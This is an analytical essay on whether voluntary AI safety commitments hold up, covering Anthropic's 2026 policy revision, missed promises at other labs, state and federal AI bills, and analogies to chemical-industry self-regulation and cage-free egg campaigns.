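Version 3, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026, was a much larger change. The table draws on GovAI's comparison of the versions.

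| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable | No such promise |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting models from theft by governments | A future commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic would explain how it had made the risks acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, with a similar explanation recommended to the industry |
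| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, including some models used only internally |

Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it grades its own progress. It says these goals are not "hard commitments". But it did add a promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's protections if they are more effective and the cost is similar, which supports the race to the top.

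Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the overhaul.

- Tests of dangerous abilities had turned out to be ambiguous, as with Claude Opus 4's knowledge of biology. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade them to act, but federal politicians were more interested in economic growth and competition.
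- One company could not meet the higher levels alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable government hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *Time* that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

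Critics replied that competitors had been racing in 2023 too, and that a promise to pause is useful because it holds even when pausing would hurt the company. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. The critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another commenter said that people had relied on the promise when they chose their careers.

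Karnofsky, who led the revision, answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. He had publicly described such promises as a way to build support for regulation, and had suggested escape clauses for them. He thought there was probably some truth in the complaints, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom. But in his own post, he conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself.

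GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They reasoned that if Anthropic was never going to pause, it was better to admit this than to leave the promise in place and later invoke the exception. They thought that relying on the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little danger. But they also thought that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, and they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding comparable reports. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already added exceptions for rivals' conduct in 2025, so version 3 can't have caused those.

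Nobody has shown that Anthropic trained a model when the policy in force required it to stop. The company changed the policy first and announced the change openly. That matters for judging its honesty, but much less to someone who had counted on the company to pause, because they lost the protection either way. Mowshowitz reports that some close observers now treat companies' safety commitments as worthless.

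That conclusion goes too far, because the promise did not reliably predict Anthropic's behaviour in either direction. Nine months after withdrawing it, the company delayed pretraining, although no rival had agreed to do the same. But without the old promise, outsiders had no way to predict the delay or insist on it.

### Missed promises at other companies

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years for research on controlling superintelligence. Within a year both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received anything close to the promised share. Although OpenAI had promised a specific share, it didn't publish how much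 computing power it had or how much the team used, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was keeping the promise until people who had worked there began to talk.

Google DeepMind broke a smaller promise and corrected the breach sooner. Google had agreed with the White House to publish safety information when it released major new models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish the first safety report until about three weeks later. Google said this was because the release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. Even a three-week delay matters, because a safety report is most useful before millions of people start using the model.

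xAI had two problems with deadlines. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, just in time for the Seoul deadline, and said it would produce a revised version within three months. The final version appeared in August, about three months late. That year xAI also began publishing the standing instructions it gives Grok, after unauthorised changes had led the model to censor political information and make racially charged statements. It promised to keep the published instructions up to date. When the Future of Life Institute checked in June 2026, xAI had last updated them in December. Perhaps the instructions had not changed in the meantime, but outsiders had no means of knowing.

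OpenAI's broken promise was the most serious of these because the team needed the computing power to do its work. Google and xAI were late to publish what they had promised, and people noticed because the promises had dates or named a particular document. OpenAI has also changed larger commitments, including its cap on investors' profits, but it did so in public, and attorneys general had a say in the terms.

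### What happened in the chemical industry

AI companies have been making these promises for only about three years, but the American chemical industry has a much longer record. In December 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies elsewhere feared that the public and governments would turn against them all. In 1988 the industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept a set of principles and six codes of practice, covering matters such as pollution, accidents and transport.

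Members reported their own progress to the association. It didn't require outside audits for more than a decade, and it didn't expel members that fell behind. The programme therefore shows what voluntary promises achieve when companies assess themselves and face no penalty, which is roughly the position of AI companies today.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that more than 3,000 facilities had to report to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They found that companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to the programme. Pollution was falling across the industry, but members reduced theirs more slowly than non-members did. They concluded that an industry can hardly regulate itself effectively without explicit penalties, because some companies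 will join for the good reputation without doing the work.

A comparison like this can mislead if members differ from non-members in ways the figures don't capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for that in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) by looking for factors that made a company more likely to join but shouldn't otherwise have affected its pollution. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

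But in a companion study that year, they found that membership reduced plant accidents by about two thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas most pollution harms other people. Companies may have followed the codes that protected them and neglected the rest. AI companies face the same temptation to neglect safety promises that mainly protect other people.

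In the 2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began to require independent certification and to publish results for individual companies. Members had to show an auditor that they had a working system for managing safety and pollution, with the first certificates due by the end of 2007. But an auditor can certify that a management system exists without establishing that the factory pollutes less. All three studies use earlier data, so they can't show whether certification improved the results.

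Penalties may matter as much as audits. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes in 2003 and found that more polluting companies tended to join programmes with no real threat of expulsion. A programme that audits its members but has no penalties might expose bad members without removing them.

AI companies are at an early stage of the same change. Anthropic already has an outside party check each year whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy, much like the chemical industry's certification. But it requires an outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that almost no company had an independent review of its safety tests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety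 auditors. Those auditors will be much more useful if they can examine the models and the original test results as well as the companies' procedures.

### Which promises have lasted

Promises to publish something have lasted best, at least among the leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have safety frameworks and have kept updating them. Anyone can see whether a document exists, and publishing it rarely slows a company down. Companies have also kept protections they had already built. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards when it revised its framework in 2026, partly because it had found it could run them at a reasonable cost.

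AI companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises about military customers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept its narrower limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its dispute with the Pentagon. This is one of the few cases in which a company kept a safety promise after it became clear what it stood to lose by doing so.

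Even that promise is hard for outsiders to check. In June 2026 an interviewer asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an air strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. If Amodei can't find out how a customer used Claude, neither Anthropic nor outsiders can be sure that the customer kept to its limits.

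AI companies have been worst at keeping promises to stop or to give up a large share of a scarce resource. A company usually makes such a promise years before it has to act, when the sacrifice is still hypothetical. By the time it must act, its models are worth far more and its rivals are closer. OpenAI's safety team was asking for computing power just as ChatGPT's success made it more valuable, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause as its tests were becoming too ambiguous to rule out danger.

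An engineer deciding whether to join Anthropic can therefore reasonably expect it to keep publishing risk reports and running its biology filters. A promise to stop at some future level of danger is a poor reason to take the job unless someone outside the company could enforce it.

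## Whether voluntary improvement helps or hinders binding law

A government is usually the outsider best placed to hold an AI company to its promises. The value of a safer company's precautions therefore depends partly on whether they make binding laws more likely.

Voluntary precautions could help by serving as a trial run that gives legislators wording to borrow and an idea of the cost. When other companies complain that a rule is unworkable, its sponsor can point to a successful company that already follows it. That company may even lobby for the rule.

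But voluntary precautions could also forestall a law, because voters and officials who see companies dealing with a problem may decide that legislation can wait. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad use a mathematical model to show when this is likely. In the model, companies facing no active regulator restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which is good for activists. Companies facing an active regulator restrain themselves to avoid regulation, which is good for the companies and bad for the activists. If AI companies behave this way, their promises are more likely to hinder legislation when a legislature is close to acting than when nobody is trying to pass a law.

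### Experiments on voluntary action and support for law

Political scientists and psychologists have tested whether mild measures weaken support for stronger ones, though not with AI. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Learning that companies had joined a fairly modest voluntary programme made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

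This last finding suggests a drawback to the race to the top. As long as some AI companies take few precautions, lawmakers can see why a law is needed. If Anthropic persuaded all its rivals to adopt modest safeguards, the industry would be safer, but the case for a law would look weaker.

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein studied a related effect in 2019, using mild government policies instead of promises by companies. They asked people whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. One group could choose the tax or nothing. Another could choose the tax, a "nudge" that would sign households up for renewable energy unless they opted out, both, or neither. In later experiments the researchers changed which policy they asked about first, and tried a similar pair of policies on pensions.

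| People compared | Stronger policy | Support without the nudge, or before hearing of it | Support with the nudge, or after hearing of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 survey respondents | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| About 400, told that the tax would make necessities dearer | Carbon tax | 45% | 26% |
| 409 survey respondents | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| 401 survey respondents | Higher social security tax | 59% | 41% |
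| 321 graduates of a public policy school | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| 320 graduates of the same school | Higher social security tax | 64% | 54% |

The drop in the last row could have been chance, as could drops of about 8 percentage points in another experiment with 800 people. But the average effect across the environmental experiments was clear, at about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect also appeared among the policy graduates, more than half of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy. Support for the carbon tax stayed at 44% when the nudge on offer was about pensions, so merely adding another option didn't cause the effect.

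The researchers could also make the effect disappear. In their final experiment, 70% of people supported the carbon tax if asked about it first, but only 60% did if asked about the nudge first. Support for the tax was 72% when the researchers explained that the nudge would reduce emissions very little, and 73% when they explained that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Support for the nudge stayed at around 80% throughout.

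This suggests that a company can take precautions without weakening support for law if it is candid about how little they achieve. Karnofsky did this when he wrote that policies like Anthropic's could never on their own make the risk very low. A company that advertises its safeguards as the strongest in the industry without saying that they are inadequate is more likely to reassure people who might otherwise demand a law.

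The effect may be smaller for AI. Hagmann and his colleagues think people favor the nudge because they hope it will let them avoid a painful tax. A law on AI safety would mostly burden a few rich companies, so voters have less reason to look for an alternative. All these experiments measured what people said shortly after reading about a policy, not how they voted or legislated. Legal researchers who studied practices such as cage-free eggs found that a company's announcement could increase support for a law, depending on people's politics, perhaps because it drew attention to the problem.

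### SB 1047: the bill that Anthropic helped to narrow

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in California, was the first test of how the better companies would behave when a strong bill was close to passing. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them before any disaster happened.

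In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill only if they amended it. It wanted the attorney general to be able to act before a disaster only if a company had failed to publish or carry out a safety plan, had lied about the plan, or if a catastrophe was imminent. Each company would decide what its own plan contained. Anthropic also asked the legislature to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models.

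Wiener accepted several of these changes in August, including the removal of the agency. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic wasn't certain of this. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta opposed it too, while Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

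Critics say that Anthropic weakened the bill and then declined to endorse it properly. Anyone can check both claims against the company's public letters. The letters don't show that Anthropic was responsible for the veto, because its final letter was much more favourable to the bill than those of its main rivals. An unequivocal endorsement might have made the veto harder for Newsom, but he was also hearing from investors and members of Congress who wanted the bill stopped.

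One critic makes the more serious charge that people representing Anthropic argued in a private meeting against making safety frameworks compulsory. This is harder to check, because the critic won't identify the meeting, which would expose a source. An employee of an AI company replied that requiring companies to have a framework is very different from fixing its contents, and that writing the ideas of 2023 into law would have been a serious mistake. Anthropic took much the same position in its letter on SB 1047, so the private remarks may have been less damning than they sound.

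Newsom's veto gives little support to the idea that voluntary promises prevent legislation. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he didn't argue that the companies were already doing enough. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which might give the public a false sense of security.

### SB 53: a voluntary framework becomes a legal duty

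Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, closely resembled what Anthropic had asked for in its letter. It required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but let them decide what it contained. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, noting that it and other leading companies already did much of what the bill required. Newsom signed it later that month.

OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In a letter to Newsom that August, it had asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had accepted similar federal or European arrangements. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, later revealed that OpenAI had served him with a subpoena demanding his private messages about the bill. Calvin called the subpoena intimidation, while OpenAI said it was investigating whether Musk, who was suing the company, had secretly funded its critics.

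The law turned some of the companies' habits into duties and added several that the frameworks had lacked.

| Subject | Voluntary framework | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing and following it | The company can stop at any time | Required, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Changing it | The company decides whether to explain | The company must publish a material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
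| Statements about catastrophic risk | No specific penalty for misleading ones | Materially false or misleading statements are illegal |
| Serious safety incidents | The company decides whether to report them | It must tell the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Employees who report a danger | Protection depends on company policy | Retaliation is illegal |
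| How safe a model must be | The company decides | The company still decides |

SB 53 could not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, because a company may still rewrite its framework if it explains why. But since the start of 2026, outsiders have been able to ask a prosecutor to act when a company doesn't follow its current framework, which was previously only a promise. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI said it had complied, and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

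The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. If breaking a framework can lead to a fine, cautious companies will leave out commitments they might later regret. Anthropic's use of a separate, weaker document to comply with SB 53 is consistent with this incentive. A law that enforces companies' own commitments therefore needs to set a minimum standard for what they must include.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. Amodei has said that Anthropic argued for a stronger law. This would be to the company's credit if it fought for these audits, but it is unclear from the public record whether it did.

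### The RAISE Act in New York

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Besides requiring safety plans, it would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who spoke for the company on policy, publicly criticised the bill that month. He said its definitions were too broad and 72 hours was too little time to report an incident. He also complained that companies might have no chance to correct a fault before facing enforcement, and that multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations were "a real risk to smaller companies". He thought that state bills should deal only with transparency and that ideally one rule would cover the whole country.

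Alex Bores, the assembly member who wrote the bill, called parts of this misleading. The bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models, so it could hardly threaten a typical start-up. Courts usually save the largest fines for severe violations, and financial companies in New York already had to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. Bores was right about small companies. Clark's claim is hard to excuse because opponents of the bill were using the same argument to suggest it would hurt start-ups.

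Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of SB 53. They dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But they kept the 72-hour deadline that Clark had opposed. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result.

The changes moved the law towards what Anthropic wanted, but that doesn't prove the company caused them, since the wider technology industry was also lobbying Hochul. SB 53 probably made the rewrite easier, because a governor who wanted a milder law could borrow one that California had already passed and a company known for safety had endorsed. The approach that helped California get a law at all may therefore have helped weaken New York's.

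### From opposing a freeze to the leaked federal bill

Anthropic at first resisted an attempt in Washington to prevent regulation, a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate was considering in June 2025. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports Amodei's argument that AI was moving too fast for such a long ban, which could leave nobody overseeing it. He used voluntary practice as an argument for law, asking for a national transparency standard and pointing out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies although no federal law required them to. The Senate removed the proposed ban the next month by 99 votes to 1, a margin too large for any single company to claim the credit.

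That March, by contrast, OpenAI had suggested in a submission to the White House that AI companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state laws. This is the clearest case of a leading AI company offering voluntary action as a substitute for regulation.

Anthropic also helped bring about a federal bill that it did not write, by announcing what its model Mythos could do in cyberattacks. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the announcement had motivated her to join him.

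Their June 2026 draft would have put binding requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Semafor lists independent safety audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections among the draft's terms. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, though not how people use them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

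Anthropic published its own proposals a week after the draft appeared. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that the company told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. According to Quartz (2026), it also asked for mandatory independent testing of the most powerful models and for a government power to delay or block dangerous ones. A reader of these proposals would have expected Anthropic to push Congress towards a strong law.

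The details of the bill that *Politico* published in October were quite different. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. As Hashim explains, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer and users, but the bill did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

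The rules for evaluators were also weak. They would register with the Commerce Department, but they could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. An AI company could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

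Both bills would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. Anthropic's draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court to restrict a model. Anthropic's draft was stronger than the other bill in a few areas. Hashim praised its rules on protecting models from theft and on AI systems that automate AI research.

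Cimino replied for Anthropic that the company wanted narrow preemption, and that the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and to hold companies liable under common law. He promised clearer wording to show that states could still set standards for evaluators. He also said that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left state regulation unconstrained. He may well be right, but that is a reason to trade preemption for a strong federal law, and his critics complained that Anthropic had offered to trade it for a weak one.

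Cimino said that Anthropic's figures for when a model can be blocked came from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses them to describe the disasters that a company must plan for. Under the draft, the government would have to show that a disaster of that size was imminent before it could block a model. The Hugging Face break-in, which alarmed the country, would probably not have met that test. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

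Anthropic's accounts of the draft are hard to reconcile. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that after the leak, a spokesperson described the draft as representing the proposals the company had been advocating since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". In December Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it and that his team had gone beyond its task. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he acknowledged mistakes in the process. If he is right, the draft is poor evidence of his intentions. But congressional staff had no way to know that, and they may have taken the draft as the most that a safety-minded company wanted.

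A further accusation against Anthropic concerns a separate Senate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that Gold's sources considered a bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. In October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by the political news outlet Punchbowl, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. Even if the report is accurate, Anthropic might have wanted either a stronger bill or a weaker one, so the report should not count for or against the company yet.

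### Money in the 2026 midterms

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group backing congressional candidates who want safety rules for AI. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with the $125 million that Leading the Future planned to spend that year. Leading the Future is a political committee whose allies want lighter regulation, and its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

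While Bores was running for Congress, Leading the Future attacked him over the RAISE Act and Public First spent money to support him. Anthropic was thus funding a defence of the legislator whose bill Clark had criticised the year before. An endorsement costs a company little, so giving $20 million to candidates who may write stricter laws than the company wants is stronger evidence that it prefers regulation to none. The gift also earned Anthropic goodwill among future members of Congress, who might listen to it when they decide how strict those laws should be.

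### Which pattern the record fits

The trial-run theory fits the transparency laws best. Companies wrote safety frameworks, California made large developers publish and follow them, and New York copied much of California's law. Legislators had more trouble with measures that companies had not already accepted. California weakened SB 1047's enforcement powers before Newsom vetoed the bill, and New York dropped its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Voluntary practice may have limited what these states would require, although the stronger measures were also more expensive and might have failed anyway. Illinois has since gone further with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

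There is less evidence that the companies' precautions have made people complacent. OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in place of state law, but Congress didn't accept the offer, and demand for regulation grew in 2026 even though most leading companies had safety frameworks by then. Frightening incidents and warnings from the companies' own staff probably outweighed any reassurance the frameworks gave, so a quieter year would be a better test of whether precautions cause complacency.

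The better companies have had a more visible effect through lobbying. Anthropic's position has depended on the likely alternative. It pushed for more regulation when the alternative was none, as with the ten-year freeze and SB 53, and asked for or offered something weaker when a stronger bill was already under discussion, as with SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. This is consistent with sincerely wanting moderate regulation, but also with wanting the mildest law it can defend. In either case, its help is most valuable to legislators who are struggling to pass anything. Legislators who have the votes for a strong bill still need to know what Anthropic's safeguards cost and how well they work, but they have good reason to write the bill themselves.

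## What works when advocates press companies to change

A company can change its conduct as soon as its managers decide to, whereas passing a law takes years and every industry it affects can fight over the wording. Karnofsky thinks people worried about AI put too much effort into regulation and too little into pressing companies directly. He told 80,000 Hours that they could learn from the campaign to get laying hens out of cages, which he called the most successful programme Open Philanthropy has had.

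### How a cage-free campaign runs

Most American laying hens used to live in wire cages too small for them to spread their wings. Around 2015, animal advocates began to win promises from companies that buy eggs. A campaign usually has five steps.

1. Advocates choose one demand that outsiders can check, which is that a company buy only cage-free eggs.
2. They ask a supermarket, restaurant chain or hotel group to pledge this in public and name a year.
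3. If it refuses, they threaten to embarrass it, and then do so with protests, advertisements and messages from customers.
4. Once it agrees, they approach its competitors, which now find it harder to call the demand unreasonable.
5. When the deadline comes, they read the company's reports, ask its suppliers or rely on an auditor. If the company has failed, they start again.

Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* explains that advocates press the companies that buy from farmers because farmers rarely change their barns until their customers require it. These companies are also easier to persuade than legislators. Lewis Bollard runs Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme, which funds many of these campaigns. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *Artificial meat is harder than artificial intelligence* that animal welfare bills in America die in agriculture committees dominated by the industry's allies,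 while a supermarket has to worry about its shoppers. Bollard has written that fewer than 50 full-time advocates won pledges from over 300 American food companies between 2015 and 2017.

A pledge can be very easy to make. Rethink Priorities' *Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments?* recounts that Marriott promised in 2013 to go cage-free by 2015 and missed the date without much comment. In 2018, after a single day of campaigning, it promised to do so by 2025. By mid-2025 it had quietly removed that promise, according to Bollard and Buckland's *Crunch time for cage-free* (2025).

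### What the pledges delivered

The figures in the table come from Faunalytics, Bollard and Buckland, the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* and a press release by the Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition of animal protection groups.

| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that have pledged to go cage-free | More than 2,750 | 2026 |
| Pledges due in 2024 that companies have kept | 93% | February 2026 |
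| Pledges due in 2025 or earlier that companies have kept | 64% | February 2026 |
| American hens living outside cages | 48% | May 2026 |
| European hens living outside cages | 62% | June 2025 |
| Hens worldwide living outside cages | 16% | 2026 |

Less than 5% of American hens were cage-free in 2010, according to *Facts & Stats* from United Egg Producers, the industry's own association. In July 2026 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) counted about 149 million cage-free hens. Few campaigns of any kind have produced a change that large.

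Companies have kept fewer of their recent promises. About 40% of all the pledges fell due in 2025, and the 64% includes earlier ones, so the rate for 2025 alone must be lower. The percentages also give a small café chain the same weight as Walmart. A commenter on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* (2025) made this objection and asked for a count of hens instead. The weighting matters because several of the largest buyers have failed to keep their pledges. Kroger pledged in 2016, weakened its policy in 2022 and now has no public plan to remove cages, according to *Kroger chose cages. Now it’s facing a global reckoning* (McInnis, 2026).

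Kroger and Target blame their broken cage-free promises on high prices or on customers who prefer cheaper eggs. Bollard and Buckland reply that a dozen cage-free eggs cost only 19 cents more to produce than caged ones. In Chicago, Target charged $1.70 more for cage-free eggs, but in Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, it sold cage-free eggs at the price it charged for caged ones in Chicago. So a company may break even a cheap promise if it can make more money by doing so.

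Part of the progress on cage-free eggs is due to law. Ten American states restrict cages or the sale of caged eggs, and Bollard and Buckland concede that such laws may be the main reason the laggards have improved at all. Faunalytics describes a study of 44 countries over 13 years that tried to separate the effect of laws from that of company pledges. After allowing for legislation, the study linked each new pledge to a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the cage-free share, or 3.5 points per hundred pledges. This is a correlation, and nobody has a full record of which companies advocates approached, when and how.

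Karnofsky may also give his old foundation too much credit. A commenter on *Cage free in the US* noted that the foundation's first cage-free grant seems to date from February 2016, after many fast-food chains had pledged to go cage-free.

Advocates won their biggest recent victory by accepting a later deadline. The supermarket group Ahold Delhaize had postponed its cage-free egg deadline by seven years, to 2032, and Vox described the campaign against it as a test of whether such campaigns still worked. In 2026 the company agreed to publish benchmarks, report every year and put shelf tags in front of cage-free eggs in more than 2,000 shops. *Some good news*, a post celebrating the agreement, calls this the strongest cage-free policy of any large American retailer. But the company still has until 2032, according to the Humane World Action Fund (2026).

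### Whether reform props up the industry

Some animal advocates think these victories do harm. Luisa Rodriguez put their case to Bollard in *Lewis Bollard on the 7 most promising ways to end factory farming*. An industry that gives up its ugliest practice is harder to campaign against, and shoppers who see "cage-free" on a box may buy more eggs because they think the hens live well. The reform would then delay the end of factory farming.

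Bollard answered that most people had never felt guilty about eggs, so the reform had little guilt to relieve. Anyone who looks into a cage-free barn still finds plenty to object to. He believes that social movements have usually advanced by small steps, but he warns that "often history tells us what we want it to tell us." Wayne Hsiung, an activist who opposed the campaigns early on, has since called them probably the most successful in the history of animal rights, judged by their influence on the industry.

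There is little direct evidence on whether welfare reforms make people complacent about animal farming. Jamie Harris, Ali Ladak and Maya Mathur (2022) had about 1,500 Americans read about welfare reforms, current farming practices or something unrelated, and then measured their opposition to animal farming. They found no clear sign that reading about the reforms made people complacent. But reading one text is a weak substitute for seeing reassuring labels for years, and the experiments on carbon taxes and nudges did find that a mild remedy can reduce support for a strong one. Demand for eggs has risen in America, Britain and the rest of Europe during the campaigns, as an opponent of reform would predict, but it might have risen anyway.

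Tucker-Davis, who has worked in animal advocacy for more than 15 years, suggests judging a reform by whether it makes the industry more or less profitable and resilient. Cage-free barns often raise costs and are harder to expand, so he thinks they can be a step towards abolition. He opposes using AI to monitor animals on factory farms, even when it improves their health, because it lowers costs and could let farmers crowd more animals together.

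By this test, the objection is stronger for AI than for eggs. A supermarket gains little from cage-free barns, but a safeguard often makes an AI model easier to sell, as training on human feedback did for ChatGPT. The measures Karnofsky wants campaigners to ask for are easy for companies to adopt, but they are also the least likely to slow a company down. Someone who wants the industry to become safer will accept that, but someone who wants it to stop has reason to prefer more burdensome demands, such as a long wait before a company uses a new model to build the next.

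### Where the comparison with AI fails

Karnofsky himself calls farm animal welfare an imperfect analogy. He told 80,000 Hours that food companies sometimes gave in when ten protesters turned up, and that AI companies are bigger and probably more willing to ignore a protest. They also have the money to fight back. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it. One was the Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers then refused to cover the group.

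Customers can put less pressure on AI companies than on supermarkets. A shopper who dislikes Kroger can go to another store, but a business that has built its software on Claude has only a few suppliers of similar quality to choose from, and switching takes work. Employees have more leverage because AI companies compete hard for them. Karnofsky suggests that because of this competition, "a little bit of whining" from employees may persuade a company to adopt a measure once it is cheap enough.

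Campaigners could also copy the egg campaigns more closely than he proposes. Those campaigns got supermarkets to make demands of farmers. The nearest equivalent of a supermarket is a bank, hospital or government department that buys AI in bulk and could refuse any model that no outsider has tested. A large buyer can ask for test results that a company would not give to a protester, and the buyer loses little if every supplier has to meet the same condition.

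The larger difficulty is deciding what to ask AI companies for. "Cage-free" has a fairly clear meaning, which changed little between 2015 and 2025. Leading American restaurants and convenience stores took an average of more than six and a half years to keep their cage-free pledges. In that time an AI company would release many generations of models, and a precaution that suited the first might be useless for the last.

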